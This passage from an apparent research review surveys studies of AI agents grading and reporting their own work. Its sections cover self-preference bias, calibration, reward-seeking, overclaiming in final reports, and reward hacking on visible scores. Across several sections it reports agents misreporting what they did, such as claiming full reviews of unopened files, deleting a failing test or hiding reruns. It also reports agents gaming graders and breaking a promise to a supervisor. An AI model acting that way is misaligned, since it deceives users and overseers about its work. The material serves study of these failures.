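Canedo concludes that GPT-5 was more lenient overall and that neither judge favoured its own family. The lack of favouritism is well supported for GPT-5, which was no more lenient with OpenAI's code than with Google's. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet. The gap between the judges' scores was smallest for Anthropic's code, about 0.4 points smaller than for Google's, as it would be if Sonnet favoured Anthropic. But with only 8 to 10 programs per company, that could easily be noise. Anthropic's code also had the highest scores, which left GPT-5 less room to score it higher than Sonnet did. The study is reasonable evidence against a large family bias, but it could have missed a small one.

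It also compared model families, and a judge may treat its own output differently from a related model's. In BOBA-Bench, OpenAI's models accepted far more of their own wrong programs than of other models'. Either self-preference or a misreading shared by the writer and the judge could explain this.

### Defending an answer already given

A model may also rate the same work differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) with patches for real software bugs. In one version, the user showed the model a patch in a new conversation and asked it to rate the patch's correctness. In another, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message before the user asked for the rating. In a third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The projects' tests showed which patches worked.

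When a model rated its own patches in a new conversation, it rated the working patch above the failing one in 99% of comparisons. That fell to 92% when the patch appeared as the model's earlier message, and to 89% when the model rated it in the same response that produced it, mainly because ratings of wrong patches rose. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the figure stayed at 99% even when they appeared as Sonnet's own messages, so the layout of the conversation alone did not cause the drop.

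Telling the model that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. In a test with insecure patches, average ratings out of 10 usually stayed within half a point, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared when the model had produced the patch earlier in the conversation, and it could be large. In one setting, the model became five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in a project's files. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

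The 99% doesn't show that models judge code well in a new conversation. Kaddour and colleagues also used separate reviewers, which scored only 51% to 58%. They tested agents on changes that averaged 107 lines across about four files, while Khullar and colleagues had models write each patch in a single step. The tasks may account for much of the difference, though nobody has tested both kinds in the same way. Khullar and colleagues also did not study long agent sessions, where a model has more earlier work to defend.

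A smaller study found less benefit from reviewing work in a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors found. Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The raw model output for these reviews no longer exists, and Song excluded one run because its records looked unreliable. The study may also understate the bias, because Claude hadn't made the errors itself and so may have been less lenient toward them.

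Models can also back down too easily when challenged. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer once they had chosen it, and resisted changing it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. So when a model changes its answer after a user asks "are you sure?", the change may be weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

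### What training rewards

Coding agents get clear feedback when a program crashes, but often get none when it runs and does the wrong thing. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave agents 20 tasks in a fictional company's business software, such as filling orders within a budget. The agents, built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote code to complete each task, and a separate program checked the final database.

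One task allowed orders only from American suppliers. The database listed each supplier's country, but the agent's code searched the suppliers' names for words such as "American", "Northern" and "Catalyst". That code runs without an error but can still choose the wrong companies. The agents almost always reported success, whether their solutions were right or wrong.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training teaches agents to treat a run without errors as success, because so much of their feedback comes from tests that pass and scripts that finish. They did not test this, and the software alone may explain the mistake. It rejected badly formed orders but not orders that broke the company's policy, so no agent, however it was trained, would have seen an error for breaking the policy.

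Training might also teach agents to act when they should do nothing. *Confident and Wrong* gave models a bug report after someone had already fixed the bug. The models still edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model. Training may not be the only cause, since the bug report also encouraged them to make changes.

There is better evidence that training affects confidence. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model earns the same whether it claims to be 35% or 99% sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that this kind of training made calibration worse. They added a penalty for misplaced confidence:

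reward = *y* − (*s* − *y*)²

Here *s* is the model's stated probability of being right, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the square of the self-assessment gap. If a model is right with probability *p*, its average penalty is

*p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*²

which is lowest when *s* = *p*. A model that is right 35% of the time has an average penalty of about 0.37 if it always says 73%, and 0.23 if it says 35%. With this reward, calibration improved.

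*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models grow more overconfident on mathematical problems during reinforcement learning. The usual reward doesn't correct overconfidence, but that doesn't explain why it grows. The models were already badly overconfident before this training, so reinforcement learning can't be the only source.

Training can also make a model pay more attention to what its grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a model trying to satisfy its grader usually behaves like one trying to do the task well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what models believe. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents which said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped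 the two preferences. If the first copy puts finishing the task ahead of honesty more often than the second does, the model is giving more weight to the grader's preferences than to the leadership's.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its work. The researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in its reinforcement learning:

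| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar pattern appeared for harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, behaviour changed much less during training. The trend was weaker or mixed on some tests, including one with ordinary programming exercises.

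These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they may differ from the released model. Højmark and colleagues also did not ask the models to grade their own work. Their result is some evidence that an agent will write code or reports to suit whatever grades them, which would raise a self-score without improving the analysis. Extending the result to self-grading is a plausible inference, and the incentive to write for the grader would be stronger if the model were also trained on its own grades.

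### What a different judge would change

Using a different model as the judge removes the tendency to defend an earlier answer, because the judge hasn't given one. A new session of the same model should also do this, and cost less, if it receives the work without the conversation that produced it.

A judge that is a different model from the writer also has no text of its own to favour. Some bias may remain if the two models are closely related, and *Who Judges Matters* cites work in which judges preferred models that behave like them. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore a sensible precaution, even though Canedo found no clear bias towards models from the same family.

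Having a different model check the work only partly removes the risk that the writer and the checker misread the task in the same way. On 16 tasks in *Confident and Wrong*, just one of the four models submitted a wrong patch in all five runs, so another model might have caught those errors. On seven others, at least three of the four models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Two of the best models may therefore make many of the same mistakes, even if different companies built them.

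In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured the benefit by adding other models to the earlier experiment with planted errors. Two reviews by new sessions of Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the work, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability to find errors rather than from using two different models. A single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, did no better than one by Opus 4.6.

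Using a different model as the judge does the least to fix problems caused by training. Other companies also train models with reinforcement learning, and all three companies' models in Kaddour and colleagues' study were overconfident. A new judge also doesn't change the habits of the agent doing the work. If the agent's code sends an order to the wrong supplier and the software accepts it, a second model that sees only the confirmation has no more reason to doubt the result than the agent did. To catch the mistake, it would have to look up the supplier's country.

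## What agents' reflections and reports leave unchecked

Besides grading its work, an agent writes reflections to guide its next attempt and, when it finishes, a report that may be the only thing the user reads. If the agent never examined a faulty step, that step will usually be missing from both.

### What a reflection starts from

Two papers from March 2023 popularized having a model critique its own work. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an answer, commented on it, and rewrote it using the comments. Each rewrite prompt included all the earlier answers and comments. The cycle ran up to four times, or ended sooner if the comments signalled that the answer was good enough. The model had no test results or answer key, so its own comments were the only feedback on its answers.

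*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a separate evaluation step. An agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A language model then reads the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note on what went wrong and what to do instead. The agent reads this note before it tries again. It keeps only the latest notes, usually one to three, to save space in the context window. A note that doesn't mention a faulty line of code won't prompt the agent to look at that line.

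The evaluator depended on the task. For questions about Wikipedia articles, it compared the agent's answer with the correct one. Household tasks took place in a text-based simulation that signalled when a task was complete, and a simple rule detected stuck agents, such as those that had taken more than 30 actions. Agents that wrote reflections completed 130 of the 134 household tasks. On the Wikipedia questions, reflections improved accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the agent its previous attempt.

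So the notes helped, but in these tasks they explained failures that something outside the model had already established. Suppose an agent learns that its chart shows sales of 1.4 million while the company's ledger shows 0.9 million. That mismatch exists whatever the model thinks of the chart, and reflecting on it may well lead the agent to the duplicated rows that caused it. An agent that only asks itself how the chart could be better has no known error to start from. A failed test that the agent wrote itself falls in between, because the program did produce the output but the model chose the expected value.

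### When nobody marks the answer wrong

Self-Refine's results show how much this matters. The table gives GPT-4's scores on five of the seven tasks:

| Task | What the score measures | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Share of replies preferred | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Making code readable | Share of variables with suitable names | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Writing a sentence with up to 30 given concepts | Share of concepts included | 15.0% | 45.0% |
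| Making code faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Solving maths problems | Share solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The weaker models also gained almost nothing in maths, though they had more room to improve than GPT-4. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, and ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT commented that everything looked good in its maths. It got about a quarter of the problems wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the models gained more than 5 points, so they could fix some of their mistakes but usually couldn't find them.

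Maths and the other tasks differ in how easily a fault shows on rereading. All of them can be checked, since anyone can count the concepts in a sentence or time a program. But a missing concept is easy to notice, while a wrong step in a plausible argument looks much like a right one. In data analysis, a missing axis label is easy to notice too, but a wrong filter is as hard to spot as a wrong step in an argument.

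These models are several years old, but outside feedback also worked better than the model's own tests in the later debugging experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In BOBA-Bench, even a failure message with no details helped the agents.

In one small study, newer models were able to find serious faults in their own research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and access to GPUs. A subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form acted as the referee. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' versions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

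The subagent never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the researchers later made. It was still too generous, mostly returning "weak reject", and it listed the most damaging objections among many minor ones. The agents typically responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One agent did run stronger experiments after a harsh review, and a later comparison overturned its main claim. Neither agent abandoned its approach and started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools, and cited its approval of early drafts in their final reports.

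This failure differs from ChatGPT's in 2023 because the agents had the criticism but didn't act on it well. The case is weaker evidence that models now judge research accurately, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

Even with a reliable outside score, an agent may not learn. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little sign that models improved over repeated games of Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the models could write down lessons between games, much as in Reflexion. In a later update, Epoch AI reports that frontier models, starting with GPT-6 Astra, now play better on average than the median human. But each model plays eight practice games before the two that count, so a high score doesn't show how much the practice helped.

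### An invented reflection log

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent how much capacity its batteries lose after 500 charges. The data file has 2,000 rows, 50 for each of 40 batteries. As a routine cleaning step, the agent's script drops every row without a temperature reading. One of the laboratory's two test rigs never recorded temperature, so this step removes 20 of the batteries. The removed batteries lost 20% of their capacity on average, and the others lost 10%. The correct average is 15%, but the agent's chart shows 10%.

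The agent gives its first draft 0.78 and revises it three times. All the entries in this table are invented:

| Round | Improvement the agent lists | Self-score | Check that would confirm it | Did the agent run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearer legend | 0.78 → 0.82 | Open the image and match each legend entry to its line | Yes |
| 2 | Better colours | 0.82 → 0.85 | View the chart in greyscale and in a colour-blindness simulator | No |
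| 3 | Smoother fit | 0.85 → 0.88 | Fit the curve without some of the batteries, then measure its error on them | No |
| None | The temperature filter, which the agent never lists | No change | Count rows and batteries before and after the filter | No |

The agent's self-score rises by 0.10, but its answer is still wrong by the same 5 percentage points. The legend is probably clearer, but the agent has redrawn the figure twice since it last looked at it, which is like changing a program after testing it. The colours may be better, but the agent only edited the colour codes. The smoother curve could be worse, because some batteries lose capacity suddenly late in life and heavy smoothing would hide the drop.

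Testing the curve on batteries left out of the fit is the right check for the curve, but it would not reveal the filter, because those batteries would come from the same filtered table. Counting the rows before and after the filter takes one line of code and would show the drop from 2,000 to 1,000.

The legend is easy to list as a flaw because it is visible in the plot, and a model can suggest a better one without running any code. To find the missing batteries, the agent has to suspect a line of code that has run without an error since the first draft.

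Good feedback prompts may make this worse. Madaan and colleagues asked for comments that were specific and suggested an action. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a text to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback, and 0 with none. By this standard, "Move the legend off the data" is a better comment than a vague worry about which batteries are in the sample, even though the worry is more important.

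Small edits are also easy for a grader to credit. It can confirm from the list of changes that the legend moved, which looks like progress, but the list doesn't show what the agent didn't examine. Self-Refine's readability score has a similar weakness, since renaming a program's variables can raise the score without changing what the program computes.

This explanation is an inference from how such loops work. To test it, researchers could plant a bad filter in many analyses and record which edits raise the self-score. A harness could also require a check and its output beside every item in a reflection. That would expose the untested claims about colours and smoothing, but it would miss the filter unless somebody had already added row counts to the required checks.

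### Reports on files the agent never opened

A final report can also claim work that the agent didn't do. OverclaimBench, the test suite in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measures this by comparing reports with transcripts. In each of its five tasks, an agent must review a set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit in each model's context window, and the prompt includes a request for the agent to report how it scoped its review.

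A program first lists the files the agent opened. It uses a lenient standard, counting a file if the agent saw even one line that appears in no other file. A judge model then compares the agent's report with that list. The researchers tested 12 models, with 20 runs per task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
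|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Reports also misled in different ways. Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed a full review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but didn't mention the unopened files in another 66%.

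The researchers had planted defects in the files to measure how much agents missed by leaving parts unread. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed even more, 77%, so an honest report did not mean a better review, though it did warn the user.

Agents covered more files when they were required to share the work with subagents. But when a review was still incomplete, agents left this out of their reports in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. One plausible reason is that the main agent sees only the subagents' summaries, which may omit what the subagents didn't review.

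These tests cover file review, not plotting or data analysis. The researchers also deliberately made the tasks demanding, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. The method could be applied to plots fairly easily, since a transcript also shows whether an agent opened the figure it says it checked. This is worth trying because Huang's physics sessions showed no sign that agents corrected their figures after looking at them.

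### Reports in everyday use

Misleading reports look much rarer in ordinary sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with agents, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A judge model checked the sessions for overselling, which includes declaring unfinished work done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. It rated a case severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences.

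Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. The headline figure of around 2% therefore applies to SWE-chat, and the combined rate is about 1%. In one session, an agent had to convert a group of tests to a new format. It deleted a failing test, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests had been converted.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, also used SWE-chat, with 5,851 sessions, but measured how much of an agent's work appears in its final message. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions in the log. The figure is low mostly because reports are short, as they should be. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Since each claim could match at most one action, a typical report could cover no more than 7% of a typical log.

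To estimate how many of the agents' claims were true, the researchers used a set of rules to match claims with actions, and a model to judge the claims that the rules couldn't place. They found no support for 35.3% of claims. But when they checked 99 of the model's judgements by hand, they agreed with only 56% of them (κ = 0.185). The model found support for 67% of those 99 claims, while the human check found support for 36%. In 37 cases only the model found support, and in seven only the human check did.

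Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report this failure and draw no conclusions from the 35.3% except that it is a lower bound, because the model was too lenient. The hand-checked sample can't be used to get a better estimate for all claims, because it contained only claims the rules couldn't classify, which the researchers chose to cover each type of verdict. It does include examples of unsupported claims. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command.

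The study also compared agents' reports with their earlier stated plans. The further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the actions, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation follows from how the measures are defined. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't be closer to the plan than to the log. The pattern is still worth watching for in data analysis, where an agent might plan to check for outliers, skip the check, and mention it in the report anyway.

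The published rates differ so much mainly because they count different things:

| Rate | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 80.4% | OverclaimBench runs with an unopened file | Claiming a full review or not mentioning the gap |
| 54.6% | All OverclaimBench runs | The same |
| 35.3% | Claims in SWE-chat reports | Automated matching found no support in the log |
| 1.8% | SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling |
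| 0.1% | Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling |

The 35.3% and 1.8% figures come from the same collection, so different users or tasks are unlikely to explain the gap. The 35.3% is a share of claims and includes small errors, while the 1.8% is a share of sessions and includes only severe cases. OverclaimBench's 80.4% covers only runs in which the agent didn't finish the job.

The same set of sessions could produce very different rates, depending on the counting method. Suppose that agents leave work unfinished in 100 of 1,000 sessions, write a misleading report in 80 of those, and that 18 of the 80 are severe. OverclaimBench's method divides the 80 misleading reports by the 100 unfinished sessions, which gives 80%, while Transluce's divides the 18 severe ones by all 1,000 sessions, which gives 1.8%.

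The type of work matters too. OverclaimBench uses long reviews that encourage agents to skip files and make skipping easy to detect, while everyday sessions include many small requests. Transluce used the same definition of severe overselling for both of its sets and still found a large difference in rates. The sets differed in users, tasks and models, so the rates alone can't show the cause. OverclaimBench is probably the closer comparison for someone who asks an agent to go through 40 data files and plot the results.

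*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares how much a reader can learn about the state of a task from the agent's reports with how much they can learn from the execution record. This suits data analysis better than counting the actions a report mentions, because a report on the battery chart could leave out 50 routine commands without harm, but not the one that removed half the batteries.

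### Research write-ups

A research paper can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each invent a new way of training language models, with 3,000 hours of GPU time per model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a human-developed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

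Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs when they struggled to make progress. Such reruns give a useless method more chances to score well by luck, and the transcripts show that both agents recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

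Both write-ups described the new methods in detail but didn't make clear how little those methods achieved, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work the methods drew on. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model with prior knowledge of the human method, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Astra didn't credit the method either, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name.

Kirgis and colleagues found no such concealment. Their agents began with ambitious claims and withdrew them when the experiments failed. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five. One agent wrote in its first completion report that its own reviewer would reject the paper.

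The choice of model can't fully explain the contrast. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it reported a negative result honestly. In Epoch AI's test, the same model had to beat a baseline score, whereas in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment it could write a paper about a method that failed. That option may have made honesty easier, but the two tests differed in many other ways and involved only a few runs.

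An honest account of the experiments can still end in an unsupported conclusion. One of the two research questions was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables was built to handle. The Opus 4.8 agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own reviewer had made the same objection, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that others would fail. The agent submitted the paper anyway, with two hours and 59% of its model budget left.

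## How repeated scoring and selection widen the gap

An agent that makes several versions of a plot and keeps the one with the highest score will usually overrate that version, even if its grader is fair. The highest score tends to go to a version that is good and also, by chance, was scored too high. If the agent then revises its work to raise the score, the gap between the score and the plot's actual quality can grow further.

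### The best of ten attempts

Suppose that an attempt has true quality *q* and the grader makes an error *e*, so the score is

*s* = *q* + *e*

Suppose *q* and *e* are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An average attempt then has a quality of 0, and the grader is unbiased because its errors average zero. The agent makes 10 attempts and keeps the one with the highest score.

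The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the chosen attempt is 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18.

Since *q* and *e* have the same distribution, each accounts for half of a high score on average. The chosen attempt therefore has an expected quality of 2.18 / 2 = 1.09. The other 1.09 is luck, which is the self-assessment gap.

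Selection still improved the work, because a single attempt has an expected quality of 0. A perfect grader would have raised it to 1.54.

If the error has a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, the results are

expected score = *m*√(1 + σ²)

expected quality = *m* / √(1 + σ²)

where *m* is the average maximum of the draws, 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100.

| Attempts | Standard deviation of the error | Expected score | Expected quality | Gap |
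|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

A more accurate grader raises quality and shrinks the gap. Halving the grader's error raises quality as much as going from 10 attempts to about 24. Extra attempts also raise quality, but they widen the gap in the same proportion.

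According to *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), if scoring errors follow a bell curve, the best of *K* scores overstates true quality by at most σ√(2 ln *K*) on average, however quality is distributed. Averaging *m* independent measurements divides this limit by √*m*, so averaging four grades halves it. But if a judge model makes the same mistake each time it grades a plot, averaging its grades won't remove the mistake.

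Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. So if all ten attempts get the same error, the agent still picks the best one, with an expected quality of 1.54, but its score is wrong by the full amount of the error. This matters when the agent uses a pass mark to decide when to stop. In the invented sales chart, an agent could make ten versions that all contain the duplicated rows. A grader that overlooks those rows would overrate all ten versions, and the agent would choose the clearest one, which would have the same six doubled bars as the rest.

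More attempts can also make the result worse if a few of them exploit a loophole. Suppose one attempt in 100 has average quality but gets a perfect score by accident, and the rest behave as before. The chance of at least one such attempt is about 10% in 10 attempts and 63% in 100. The expected quality of the chosen attempt falls from 0.98 with 10 attempts to 0.65 with 100.

Something similar happened in SpecBench with the C compiler that was really a lookup table. According to Zhao and colleagues, the search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search chose the lookup table, which failed every hidden test, because it scored higher on the visible ones.

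### Luck on a small test set

A score can partly reflect luck even when a program marks every answer correctly. If an agent tests its work on only 16 questions, some versions will happen to suit those questions. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 add the same kind of luck to their reported accuracy when test results influence which experiment they keep.

Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used.

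When the loop used 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the 600 questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. When most revisions do harm, a rule that keeps whichever version scores higher will accept some of the harmful ones. Suppose a revision lowers accuracy by 2 points and the measured change has a standard error of 2 points. It will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain will average about 1 point.

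Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including statistical tests, but these did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. Using 256 questions instead of 16 raised the smaller model's true gain in question classification from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference in maths.

GEPA, an established tool for improving prompts, had the same problem. With 16 validation questions, its scores implied a gain of 38.8 points in question classification, but the true gain was 19.2. In sorting bank customers' requests, the implied gain was 18.8 points and the true gain was 1.2. In maths, the score rose by 6.2 points, but the resulting program was 0.9 points worse than the original.

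### Revisions that aim at the grade

In these calculations, luck raises the score without anyone aiming for it. In a revision loop, the agent reads the grader's comments before it writes the next version, so it can adjust its work toward whatever the grader scores highly.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They used 23 personal essays from college applications and had the same model play both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on an essay and scored it from 1 to 10 using a rubric, and the author used the comments and scores to rewrite it. Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of essays for each model.

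The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays using the same rubric. Three people scored each essay, and nobody saw more than one essay from the same series.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human scores levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few rounds.

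GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The gap also depended on how much history the author and judge shared. With GPT-3.5, it was clear when both could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role could see more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but it may still have existed, since each combination had only 23 series.

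Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge drift toward essays that both misjudge, because they are the same model and share the same weaknesses. One of their own results counts against this explanation, because a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that scored each essay without the history gave scores close to the human ones. The history probably made the judge more generous, perhaps because it showed that the author had followed the judge's advice.

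In one of the GPT-4 examples, the author followed the judge's advice by inventing personal stories. The original was a short essay about happiness without any. When the judge asked for personal examples, the author made up a lonely semester at college, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. When the judge asked for more, the author added a friend named Lisa, a successful lawyer. The judge had only the text, so it could not tell that these details were made up. Similarly, an analysis agent could respond to a judge's request for error bars by drawing some without calculating them.

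Explanations can also earn higher grades just for their wording. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred wording, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

### Gains that exist only on the visible score

Coding agents usually optimise a measured result rather than a judge's opinion, but they can still improve the number without improving the work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a forerunner of SpecBench, examines how often this happens when Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 run for 100 steps on two sets of tasks.

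In the 43 tasks from KernelBench, an agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The agent could see how fast the kernel ran by itself, but the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained when it used the kernel. In the 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, the agent wrote programs for problems such as scheduling and packing. It could see its score on a limited set of cases, and the hidden score covered the full set.

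The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. This happened in 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs. Without countermeasures, the rates for individual models ranged from 70.5% to 84.0% on KernelBench and from 33.3% to 55.7% on ALE-Bench.

On KernelBench, the problem grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The paper's summary describes these figures as the rate of reward hacking, but its results section describes them as the gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible score and the share that improved on the hidden one. The second definition may explain why 57.8% is below the overall rate of 73.8%.

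As in SpecBench, "reward hacking" is a broad label here. An agent can exploit the visible test, for example by turning off calculations that training needs. But a real speedup to one operation can also fail to show up when the whole model is trained. If an operation takes 2% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which normal variation in timing could hide. On ALE-Bench, a program may suit the visible cases better than the others. Selection would widen the gap over 100 steps even if the agent never looked for exploits, so the rise does not show how much of the gap came from the agent aiming at the score.

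The researchers also tested self-critique. At certain points, the harness gave the model its past changes and scores and prompted it to assess whether it was exploiting the test. If the model answered yes, the harness added a warning to later prompts. The table gives the share of runs that counted as reward hacking, averaged over the three models.

| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
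|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, chosen at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score lowered the rate by 19 points on KernelBench and raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. The result for 15% of steps is hard to trust, because there is no obvious reason for 15% to work when 10% and 20% don't. The reviews added no new tests, so the model had to recognise an exploit from the same visible scores that the exploit had raised.

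SpecBench later tested much longer programming tasks, and more search did not reliably close the gap either. In several setups, the worst gaps grew as the search continued.

### When the grade becomes the reward

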